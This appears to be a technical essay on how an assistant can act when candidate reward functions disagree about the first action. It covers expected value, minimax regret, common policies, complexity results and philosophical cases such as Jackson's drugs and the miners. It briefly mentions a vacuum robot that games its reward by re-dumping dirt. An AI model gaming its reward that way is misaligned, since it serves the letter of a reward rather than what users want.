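# Acting under reward uncertainty when no action is good under every candidate reward

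## The problem of candidate rewards that disagree about the first action

An assistant faces reward uncertainty when it has to act for someone without knowing exactly what that person wants. The assistant might be a household robot, a program that edits files, or a language model with a one-line instruction. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the assistant might do, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. An uncertain assistant has to consider several such functions, called candidate rewards. Often they agree about the next step, and the uncertainty does no harm yet. The problem is harder when they disagree about the first action, so that every available choice is a mistake under at least one of them.

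Assistants end up with several candidate rewards because people find rewards hard to write down. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people struggle to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, that a full specification needs a number for every action in every situation, and that people easily confuse what is good now with what leads to good things later. Even a reward that looks sensible can produce bad behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. An assistant that keeps several candidates avoids relying on a single faulty reward, but it then needs a way to choose an action when the candidates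 disagree.

### The assistance game

The usual model is the assistance game, in which an assistant and a user act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the user knows. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues gave an early version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). The user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook, and the two take turns acting. The assistant sees everything the user does but not the goal. Each goal defines an ordinary decision problem in the same kitchen, and the assistant doesn't know which of these problems it faces.

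Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the user as a second player, who has a reason to teach the assistant because its ignorance harms them both. For years researchers worked only with very small games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

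A state is the situation at a given moment, such as where the boxes are. An action is what the assistant does in that state, and a policy is a plan that gives an action for every state that might come up. The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of policies for the user and the assistant depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, so the assistant doesn't need to remember anything else about their history.

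The long-run value of an action, written Q in the literature, is the reward from the action plus all the reward that follows from it. Here, Q is the value when all later actions are the best possible under the reward being considered. An action is best under a candidate reward when no other action has a higher Q under that reward.

### The boxes in the hall

A user says "deal with the boxes in the hall" and leaves the assistant to do it. Under reward 1 the user wants the boxes gone, and under reward 2 the user wants to keep the contents. The assistant considers the two equally likely and has four options.

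| Action | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes away | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Unpack them | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Move them to the garage | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

These are stipulated long-run values. The 6 for the garage already accounts for someone having to move the boxes again, and the 2 for doing nothing reflects that the hall stays blocked and the user has to do the job.

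The expected value of an action is its average over the belief, here half of one number plus half of the other. The garage has the highest expected value, 6. An assistant that follows this average needs only the table. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a rule of the same form, in which an assistant unsure of a person's goal averages the long-run cost of each action over its belief and takes the action with the lowest average. The rule treats the uncertainty as if it would vanish after the current step, so an action's value doesn't include the benefit of what the assistant might learn from it.

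Regret under a given reward is the value lost by not following the optimal policy for that reward. The best available value is 10 under either reward, so the garage has a regret of 4 under both. Throwing the boxes away has no regret under reward 1 and a regret of 10 under reward 2. Authors measure regret against different benchmarks. Fern and colleagues compare their assistant with an oracle that knows the user's goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a user and an assistant who interact many times, and compare the pair's performance with that of the best joint policies in hindsight.

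Regan and Boutilier build a decision rule, called minimax regret, that needs no probabilities. The rule takes each policy's largest regret under any candidate reward and picks the policy for which that largest regret is smallest. This guarantees that, whichever candidate turns out to be the true reward, no other policy would have done better by more than that amount, which is 4 for the garage. They contrast minimax regret with maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest value is highest, and find that maximin leads to conservative policies.

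All three rules pick the garage, but how prudent doing nothing looks depends partly on the rule. By expected value it is the worst option, well behind throwing the boxes away. By largest regret it comes second, because a loss of 8 is smaller than a loss of 10, and maximin also puts it second.

Which action has the highest expected value also depends on the assistant's belief about what the user wants. If the assistant becomes 70 percent sure that the user wants the boxes gone, throwing them away has an expected value of 7, which is higher than the garage's, though its largest regret is still 10. The garage has the highest expected value only while the probability of reward 1 is between 40 and 60 percent.

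### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. An assistant that knew the true reward would get 10 in either case. Without that knowledge, its best expected reward is 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 4, and a question that gets a full and truthful answer is worth asking if the loss of the user's time and attention amounts to less than 4.

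Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The user puts some weight between 0 and 1 on paperclips and the rest on staples, and the robot initially treats every weight as equally likely. Without more information, it should make 50 of each, which has a value of 50, because making only paperclips or only staples has an expected value of 45.

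Now suppose the user goes first and makes two items while the robot watches. The user makes two staples when the weight on paperclips is below a third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it should act as though the weight were one sixth, and making 90 staples then has an expected value of 75. Averaged over the three things the user might do, the robot's output is worth about 66.7. The demonstration adds 16.7, and knowing the exact weight would add only 17.8.

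The office supplies example also shows that whether an action is a compromise depends on which rewards are candidates. If the two candidates were that the user cares only about paperclips or only about staples, making 50 of each would be best under neither, as with the garage. If every weight in between is also possible, making 50 of each is the best choice for a user whose weight on paperclips is between four ninths and five ninths.

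### When the early steps are the same

In many tasks, the candidate rewards agree about the first action. Rohin Shah, first author of the 2020 paper "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", described one of its examples on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

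Shah pointed out that a robot cannot form this plan if one module first settles what the user wants and a second module then acts on the result, because the plan includes useful work before the question and later steps that depend on an answer the robot doesn't have yet. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) represents such a plan as one action to take now and a further plan for each observation the assistant might make next. In the paper's cooking example, the robot prepares meat, then a second slice of bread if the user responded with bread, or more tomatoes if the user responded with tomatoes.

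In the pie example, suppose the right filling is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and the three fillings are equally likely. A robot that never learns the right filling can expect 3.3, so perfect information is worth 6.7, more than in the hall example. But the relevant quantity is the expected loss from taking one step now and learning the reward only afterwards. This loss is zero for the pie, because the robot can start with the crust. For the boxes it is at least 4, since putting them in the garage loses 4 on average, throwing them away or unpacking them loses 5, and doing nothing loses 8.

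Other tasks also begin with actions that suit many candidate rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues note that in the Minecraft game, digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the house the user wants, while the final decorations take much more. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give the example of an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before the first customer arrives. They prove that if an assistant learns the true reward only later, its expected value splits into the reward it collects in the meantime, averaged over the candidates, and its ability to do well after learning which candidate is true. If it never learns the true reward, only the average counts.

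The crust does well on both parts. In the hall the two parts conflict, because throwing the boxes away has a high payoff under reward 1 but makes it impossible to satisfy reward 2.

When candidate rewards disagree about the first action, the assistant also loses the chance to learn more while doing something useful. Shah describes a robot that starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which gives it time to notice the user gathering ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. An assistant in front of the boxes has no such harmless chore, and evidence that arrives after the boxes have gone to the dump is of no use. Some of the more encouraging theoretical results exclude this danger by assumption. Fern and colleagues show that a simple short-sighted assistant has low regret in a restricted version of their game, where the assistant's actions can be unhelpful but never hurt the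 user.

Shah chose the pie example to illustrate a benefit of assistance, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have a first action that is good under every candidate reward. Even making the crust is safe only under the candidate rewards the robot considers. If Alice might want ice cream instead of pie, making the crust could waste flour.

### Where the disagreement begins

A common action is optimal now under every candidate reward, given optimal play afterwards. A common policy is a whole plan that is optimal under every candidate reward. The pie has a common action, making the crust, but no common policy, because the fillings differ. The boxes have neither. If a common policy exists, the assistant can follow it and ignore the uncertainty. There are formal tests for a common action, but the boxes are simple enough to check by looking at the table, where the highest numbers in the two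 columns are in different rows.

How finely we divide a task into actions affects where the candidate rewards start to disagree. If the assistant has to walk to the hall before it can touch the boxes, walking there is good under every candidate reward, and the disagreement begins one step later. The pie robot reaches the same point once the crust is ready, though it loses little by waiting for Alice. The "first action" therefore means the first one the assistant can take after it finishes the work that all the candidates share.

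The assistant then has four remaining options. It can take a compromise action, such as moving the boxes to the garage, which is best under neither reward but tolerable under both. It can follow a randomized policy, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to throw the boxes away or unpack them, which gives the user an even chance of the best result under either reward. It can take the default action, or no-op, by leaving the boxes in the hall and accepting whatever follows. Or it can query the user before acting, using some of the user's time to find out which reward is the true one.

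## Theorems on when one action is best under every candidate reward

Before an assistant chooses a compromise, a coin toss, inaction or a question, it should check whether any action is best under every candidate reward. A task larger than the boxes may have thousands of states and a continuous range of candidate rewards, in which case the assistant needs a test other than reading a table.

### Common actions and common policies

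For a given state and candidate reward, call the actions with the highest Q value the best set. It usually holds one action, or several if they tie. The common actions at a state s are the actions that belong to the best set of every candidate reward:

C(s) = the intersection, over all candidate rewards R, of {a : Q_R(s,a) = max_b Q_R(s,b)}

In the boxes example, the set of best actions is {throw away} under reward 1 and {unpack} under reward 2, so C(s) is empty. In the pie example, C(s) contains making the crust.

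A common policy requires more than a common first action. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the optimal policies for a reward are exactly those that pick one optimal action in each state. A policy that is optimal from every starting state under every candidate therefore exists exactly when C(s) is non-empty in every state, and the assistant can build one by picking any action from C(s) in each state. If the assistant always starts in the same state, only the states it might reach from there matter.

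We can also loosen the condition. An action is common within a tolerance ε if, under every candidate reward, its Q value is at most ε below the highest. Every action qualifies if the tolerance is large enough. Turner shows that if all rewards lie between b and c, every policy is within c − b of optimal, with value measured as an average per step. So the informative number is the smallest ε at which some action qualifies. It is 4 for the boxes, where moving them to the garage qualifies, and 0 for the pie.

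### Three quantities that are zero when the candidates agree

The minimax regret, meaning the largest regret of the policy that the rule picks, is zero exactly when a common policy exists. Regret can't be negative, because no policy does better than the optimal one. So a policy whose largest regret is zero has no regret under any candidate, which makes it optimal under all of them. Conversely, a common policy has no regret under any candidate. In a finite decision problem with a finite list of candidates, or a closed and bounded range of them, some policy attains the minimum, so if the minimax regret is zero, some policy achieves it.

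Write V_R(π) for the value of plan π under reward R. The value of perfect information is then

E[max_π V_R(π)] − max_π E[V_R(π)]

where E is the average over the assistant's belief. This is zero exactly when one plan is optimal under every reward that has positive probability. To see why, take the plan with the highest expected value. The difference above is the average of that plan's regrets, weighted by the belief. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. In the other direction, a plan that is optimal under all those rewards makes the two terms equal. Minimax regret takes no account of probabilities, so a candidate with probability zero can raise it without affecting the value of information.

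The cost of acting before the answer has the same form, with first actions in place of whole plans:

E[max_a Q_R(s,a)] − max_a E[Q_R(s,a)]

By the same argument, this loss is zero exactly when there is a common first action, one that is best under every reward with positive probability.

The loss from getting the answer one step late is never larger than the value of perfect information. Any plan that begins with action a is worth at most Q_R(s,a) under reward R, so the assistant does at least as well getting the answer one step late as never getting it. The difference between the two quantities is the value the answer still has after the first step, which is the full 6.7 for the pie and zero for the boxes.

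The three quantities can also differ when none of them is zero. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Alice wants ice cream instead of pie. Making the crust has a Q value of 10 if she wants pie and 9 if she wants ice cream, because the flour goes to waste. Waiting for her has a Q value of 8 if she wants pie, because dinner is late, and 10 if she wants ice cream. No common action exists, and the smallest workable tolerance is 1. But the expected loss from acting before the answer is only 0.1, because there is only a 10 percent chance that making the crust is the wrong choice.

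The sizes of the quantities depend on the units of the candidate rewards, but the zero tests don't. If we triple every value under reward 1 in the hall, throwing the boxes away has an expected value of 15 and the garage has 12, so the recommendation changes. The set of best actions under each reward stays the same, and C(s) is still empty. An assistant can therefore tell whether its candidate rewards agree without knowing how to compare a point of one with a point of another.

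### Checking a range of rewards at its corners

The geometry depends on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) weight the reward for each state and action by its visit count, which is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. Their simplest example is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen, its value is 1 + 3 = 4.

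If policy π does at least as well as policy π′ under both R1 and R2, it also does at least as well under αR1 + βR2 for any non-negative numbers α and β. Because value is linear in the reward, this follows from multiplying the first inequality by α and the second by β, then adding them. Turner concludes that a policy optimal for two rewards is optimal for every non-negative combination of them. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex cone with flat sides.

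If a continuous range of candidate rewards is a polytope, meaning a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, a policy only needs to be checked at the corners. Every reward in the range is a weighted average of the corners, so a policy that is optimal at all of them is optimal throughout. No policy passes this check for the robot that makes paperclips and staples, because the best output is 90 paperclips at one end of the range and 90 staples at the other.

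If the list of candidate rewards is finite, there is an even shorter test. The assistant averages the rewards with equal weights, finds a policy that is optimal for the average, and compares its value with the optimal value under each candidate. If any policy is optimal under every candidate, this one is too, because a loss under one candidate could only be offset by exceeding the optimum under another, which is impossible.

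The corner check works for whole policies but can fail for first actions. Suppose that Alice wants either apple or cherry pie, and that the robot could instead start by buying a cake worth 6 to her in either case. Making the crust has a Q value of 10 under both rewards, so it is a common action. Now add a third candidate reward halfway between the two, under which either pie is worth 5 and the cake is therefore better. The crust is best at both corners but not in the middle, because its Q value at each corner depends on going on to make a different pie.

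### Why agreement in pairs is not enough

Comparing candidate rewards two at a time can mislead an assistant. Suppose it has to order one of three lunches, and the user dislikes exactly one of them.

| Lunch | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sets of best lunches under rewards 1, 2 and 3 are {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}. Rewards 1 and 2 share lunch b, rewards 2 and 3 share lunch c, and rewards 1 and 3 share lunch a, but no lunch is in all three sets. If the three rewards are equally likely, every lunch has an expected value of two thirds, and the expected loss from acting before the answer is one third. The loss would be zero if the assistant could rule out any one of the three rewards.

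A triangle with the lunches a, b and c at its corners shows why the failure occurs. Each point in the triangle represents fixed probabilities with which the assistant chooses among the lunches. The points that are optimal under reward 1 form the side between a and b, and the points that are optimal under each of the other two rewards form a different side. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point is on all three, so no choice of probabilities is optimal under every reward.

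Helly's theorem gives the size of the groups we have to check. In d dimensions, if every d + 1 members of a finite family of convex sets have a point in common, then the whole family does. The same holds for an infinite family of closed and bounded convex sets. The triangle is two-dimensional, so we have to check groups of three rather than pairs.

The theorem applies to policies because the visit counts of all policies, including randomized ones, form a convex polytope. Requiring regret of at most ε under one candidate reward cuts this polytope with a plane, and the part that remains is still convex. So a policy with regret of at most ε under every candidate exists exactly when each group of d + 1 candidates has a policy that meets this limit for all candidates in the group. For a single choice among m actions, d is m − 1. If all the candidate rewards are weighted sums of the same k features,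 such as speed, cost and tidiness, only the k feature totals matter and d is at most k.

Groups of this size are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are m actions and m candidates, and each candidate rules out exactly one action, a different one for each candidate. Any m − 1 candidates then leave one action that none of them rules out, but all m together rule out every action.

Helly's theorem does little to speed up the check. A thousand candidates built from two features contain about 166 million groups of three, while the averaging test requires solving only about a thousand ordinary planning problems. The theorem is more useful for explaining a failure. If a thousand such candidates share no policy, then some three of them share none, and those three show a designer which candidates conflict.

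In the lunch example, a tolerance widens each side of the triangle into a strip. The three strips first meet when ε is one third, at the point where the assistant orders each lunch with probability one third. Without randomizing, the assistant needs a tolerance of at least 1. Randomizing makes no difference at zero tolerance, because a randomized policy with no regret can only use actions that are optimal under every candidate.

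### Why unrestricted candidates rarely agree

If the list of candidates may contain any reward at all, no action is guaranteed to be best under every candidate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function. One such function gives a reward of 1 when the assistant takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, and any departure from it receives less. Two rewards of this kind, built from policies with different first actions, are enough to make C(s) empty.

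Turner proves that changing the sign of a reward reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy for R is the worst for −R. If an assistant considers both R and −R possible, one policy is best for both only when all policies are equally good.

Turner also proves that almost every reward function has a single best action in each state, apart from actions with identical effects, so ties are unlikely to make one action best under every candidate. If there are four actions, each equally likely to be best under a candidate reward drawn at random, three independent candidates share a best action with probability 1 in 16, and ten candidates with probability 1 in 262,144.

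But actions are seldom equally likely to be best. Much of Turner's thesis shows that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a choice of nine, and each of the ten rooms is equally likely to be the best under any candidate reward. With ten independent candidates, the probability that the second door is best under all of them is 0.35, but the probability that the same room behind it is also best under all of them is about one in a billion. In a structured environment, one first action can therefore be best under every candidate fairly often, even when a single policy almost never is.

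It is much harder for two rewards to agree on the whole ranking of policies than to share an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues ask when two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over all randomized policies, this happens only if the two rewards give the same ranking or one of them gives every policy the same value. In their cleaning example, rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen conflict with rewards of 1, 1 and 1, because cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms under the first list and worth less under the second. Yet cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both. If the robot has time for only one room, different rewards can have different optimal policies. Cleaning the kitchen is optimal under rewards of 1, 2 and 3, while cleaning the attic is optimal under rewards of 3, 2 and 1.

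### Conditions that guarantee agreement

Some differences between candidate rewards never affect the choice of action. One is potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning by rewarding progress. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every action's Q value at s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best set stays the same. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best set either. An assistant can treat candidates that differ only in these ways as a single candidate.

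A shared subgoal can also guarantee a common first action. Suppose the assistant earns nothing until it reaches some state g, such as having the crust ready, and that continuing from g has positive value under every candidate. If it arrives after T steps, its value under reward R is γ^T times the value of g under R. The value of g may differ between candidates, but under all of them it is best to begin by maximizing the expected value of γ^T, which roughly means reaching g quickly. The argument fails if a faster route carries a larger penalty, because the value of speed relative to that penalty may differ between candidates.

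The candidates also have to share a discount factor, γ. Someone choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later should take the 1 if γ is below one half and wait if it is above. Turner works out which deterministic environments allow the best choice to change with γ in this way, and suggests that the vast majority do. An assistant that knows exactly what its user likes, but not how patient the user is, may therefore still have no action that is best under every candidate.

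### Necessarily optimal solutions

Operations researchers have studied a version of this question in linear programs, where a planner chooses quantities to maximize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. Inuiguchi and Sakawa (1994), in *Possible and necessary optimality tests in possibilistic linear programming problems*, studied programs whose objective weights are uncertain. A possibly optimal solution is optimal for at least one admissible set of weights, and a necessarily optimal solution is optimal for all of them. Both properties can hold to a degree, but they become yes-or-no when the planner knows only an interval for each weight.

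Planning under a given reward function is a linear program. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write it with visit counts as the variables and rewards as their weights in the objective. The constraints make visits into each state match visits out of it. A common policy, one that is optimal under every candidate reward, is therefore a necessarily optimal solution of this program.

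Hladík's *Complexity of necessary efficiency in interval LP and MOLP* proves that checking whether a solution is necessarily optimal is co-NP-complete in general, even with a single objective. It is easy to prove that a solution is not necessarily optimal by giving one set of weights under which another solution is better, but no known method can efficiently confirm every solution that is necessarily optimal.

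The problem is easy when the solution is a non-degenerate corner, where exactly as many limits bind as there are quantities to choose. Suppose an assistant has ten hours to divide between two chores, and at most six hours on the first chore are useful. Spending six hours on the first and four on the second is optimal whenever an hour on the second is worth at least zero and an hour on the first is worth at least as much as an hour on the second. If the first is worth between 3 and 5 an hour and the second between 1 and 2, the least favorable comparison is 3 against 2, so the plan is optimal for every value in those ranges. If the second might be worth 4, the plan is no longer optimal in every case, because the first might be worth only 3.

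Hladík's algorithm does this for each inequality, using the least favorable end of each interval. With 30 uncertain weights, it needs 30 sums, instead of a check of each of the more than a billion corners of the box of possible weights. When the planner has several objectives, even this special case is co-NP-complete. The analogue for several objectives is a necessarily efficient solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general. Hladík lists the case of a bounded set of solutions as open.

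When the candidate rewards form a polytope, we can use linear programming to check whether a policy is optimal from every state under all of them. Oh and Kim use the fact that a policy is optimal from every state exactly when changing its action in any single state would not improve it. This gives one inequality, linear in the reward, for each pair of state and action. For each inequality, we can solve a linear program to find the candidate reward that comes closest to violating it.

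We can test any policy that is optimal for a reward strictly inside the polytope. Suppose a common policy exists, meaning one that is optimal from every state under every candidate. Its value minus the value of the policy we picked is linear in the reward, never negative within the polytope, and zero at the interior reward. A linear function can only do this if it is zero everywhere in the polytope, so the policy we picked is also common. If the policy we picked fails the test, no common policy exists. The test can be too strict for an assistant with a fixed starting point, because it also rejects a policy for mistakes in states that the assistant never visits.

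Measuring the size of a disagreement between candidate rewards is harder than detecting it. Oh and Kim cite a proof that computing the minimax regret policy for a polytope of rewards is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe are intractable.

### How many policies would be enough

When no single policy is optimal under every candidate reward, we can ask how many policies it would take to cover them all. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. If planning is slow, the operator can prepare a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal policy for each possible price, leaving out any policy that is never optimal.

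Oh and Kim give an algorithm for finding a set of policies that includes an optimal one for each candidate reward. It divides the candidate rewards into regions, each containing the rewards for which a particular policy is optimal. It starts in one region and crosses boundaries into neighboring ones until it finds no new regions. If a single region covers all the candidate rewards, one policy is optimal under all of them. The number of regions can overstate how much the candidate rewards disagree, since many of the policies may differ only slightly in value.

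*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that accounts for these differences in value. A planner prepares k policies, learns which candidate is true, and then uses the one with the lowest regret. The planner chooses the k policies to make the largest remaining regret as small as possible. With k = 1 this is ordinary minimax regret, so it is zero exactly when a common policy exists. In the boxes example, the regret is 4 with one policy and zero with two. Two policies also cover the three candidates in the lunch example, because anyone who dislikes a will eat b.

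Lutz and colleagues allow the candidates to differ in how the world works as well as in the reward, which makes the problem much harder. They prove that minimizing regret is NP-hard even for k = 1, because deciding whether one policy has zero regret can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause becomes a candidate world, and each variable becomes a state where the policy picks true or false. In each world, the policy earns its reward only if one of its picks satisfies that world's clause, so the picks of a policy with zero regret in every world satisfy the whole formula.

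In this proof, every candidate has the same reward and only the effects of actions differ. If only the rewards differ, the averaging test settles the case k = 1 efficiently, but larger values of k are still hard. With a single state, the planner has to pick k actions that include at least one of each candidate's best actions. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard when k is part of the input.

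In experiments on six kinds of problem, Lutz and colleagues found that the largest drop in regret always came from adding a second policy. In two of the six, a power-management task and a grid world with holes in the ice, two policies eliminated the regret. Most of these benchmarks vary the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about uncertain rewards.

The exception is a maintenance task, in which a machine wears out and the planner can wait, service, repair or replace it. The 18 candidates differ only in the costs of repair and replacement. In the version with six states, the optimal policy for the average of the 18 rewards has a maximum regret of 580, so no policy is optimal for all 18. The best single policy has a maximum regret of 555. With the discount factor of 0.999, that is about 0.56 per step, compared with a repair cost of between 0.5 and 2.9.

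Adding a second policy doesn't always reduce the largest regret. If the pie robot has to choose complete recipes in advance, its largest regret is 10 with either one or two recipes, because Alice may want a filling that is missing, and falls to zero with three. This measure counts whole policies, so it doesn't reflect the crust that all three recipes share. If we count first actions instead, one is enough for the pie, while the boxes require two.

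## Thought experiments in which the right choice is best on no single view

Moving the boxes to the garage is not the best action under either reward, so anyone who chooses it knows that a better action exists. Philosophers have argued about choices like this since at least 1980, testing their principles on short invented cases in which the option that seems right is certain not to be the best.

### A doctor with three drugs

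Frank Jackson's 1991 case is the classic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

It seems clear that Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two drugs would do John more good. Many philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "ought". In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, because she would do so if she knew everything. In the belief-relative sense, she ought to prescribe A. We would blame her for prescribing B even if John recovered, and "prescribe the cure" is useless advice to someone who can't identify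 it.

Other philosophers accept only one of these senses. Mason notes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that W. D. Ross changed his mind after H. A. Prichard convinced him that what is right depends on the agent's beliefs.

Jackson's case counts against the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best. That rule excludes A, the only safe choice, because A has no chance of being the best drug, while B and C each have some. Weighing outcomes by their probabilities gives a more sensible answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's worked example, a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. With those values, if B and C are equally likely to be the cure, A has an expected value of 90 and the other two have 0.

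### Ten miners and two shafts

Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, credits the example to Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) as well as to Jackson. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made the mining version famous in 2010, and *The miners paradox* reproduces their text. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the water is rising. The rescuers don't know which, and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water runs into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

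| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The safe option gives up more here than in Jackson's case, where John loses only a full cure for his skin. Leaving both shafts open guarantees the death of one miner whom the rescuers could have saved. Kolodny and MacFarlane still take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither.

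The case also raises a puzzle about logic. *The Miner Puzzle* (Pruss, 2011) lists five claims that all seem true: (1) one of the two shafts holds the miners; (2) if that shaft is A, the rescuers should block A; (3) if it is B, they should block B; (4) it is false that they should block A; and (5) it is equally false that they should block B. The first three imply that the rescuers should block A or should block B, which contradicts the last two.

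Some philosophers respond by giving up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". A less drastic response is that "should" changes meaning between the claims. The two conditional claims are true in the fact-relative sense and the two denials are true in the belief-relative sense, but no single sense makes all five claims true. The conditionals may sound right because rescuers who learned that the miners were in A should block A.

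### What an invented case can test

A thought experiment fixes all the facts, so readers can work out exactly what a rule implies and compare it with their own judgment. "Do what is most likely to be best" fails this test in both cases, but neither case shows that expected value is the right replacement. The largest possible regret from blocking neither shaft is one life, compared with ten for blocking either. Blocking neither also saves at least nine miners, whereas blocking either might save none. Minimax regret and maximin therefore lead to the same choice as expected value.

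As with the boxes, changing the probabilities makes the rules disagree. If the rescuers become 95 percent sure that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 9.5 miners on average, so expected value favors it. The other two rules still favor leaving both shafts open. The right choice is much less obvious in this version, so this version is weaker evidence for any rule.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list three conditions for what philosophers now call a Jackson case. The agent should choose an option that is not the best, she knows that it is not the best, and every other option would be unacceptably reckless. Nothing in the literature on these cases shows how many real decisions meet all three conditions. Jackson stipulates that a nearly perfect third drug exists and that Jill can't find out more. A real doctor might have no such drug,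 or might be able to learn more by asking a pharmacist.

### Uncertainty about what matters

Jill and the rescuers know what they want but lack facts about how to get it, whereas an assistant with several candidate rewards may know all the facts and be unsure what is worth wanting. MacAskill and Ord (2018) construct a case of this second kind in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a welfare of 50, half that of a healthy person, or cure Charlotte completely, giving her a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both survive with a welfare of 49.

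Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she is evenly divided between a theory on which chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and one on which it has the same value as human welfare.

| Option | Value if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Value if it counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

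Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both theories, so Susan can be certain that it is wrong. Giving everything to one patient is right on one theory and a grave wrong on the other. MacAskill and Ord conclude that she should split the vial. They also use the case against the philosopher Jacob Ross, who says the central question is which moral theory to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to do what would be best if it were true. Susan shouldn't accept either theory in this sense, because splitting the vial isn't the best option on either one.

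An option that looks like a compromise can also be the worst one available. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case with ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in the other. The decision maker is evenly divided between a view on which every animal counts equally and a view on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Leaving both shafts open to the floodwater saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Dividing the bricks for blocking a shaft between the two kills every animal, because the water washes the bricks in, so both views rank this option last.

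The giraffe case is also less clear-cut than Susan's. If value is measured by the number of survivors, leaving the shafts open is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second, an average of 13.5. Saving only the canaries averages 12.5. Two fewer surviving canaries would reverse the order, as would the slightly lower values of 16 and 8 in Kaczmarek and colleagues' table.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

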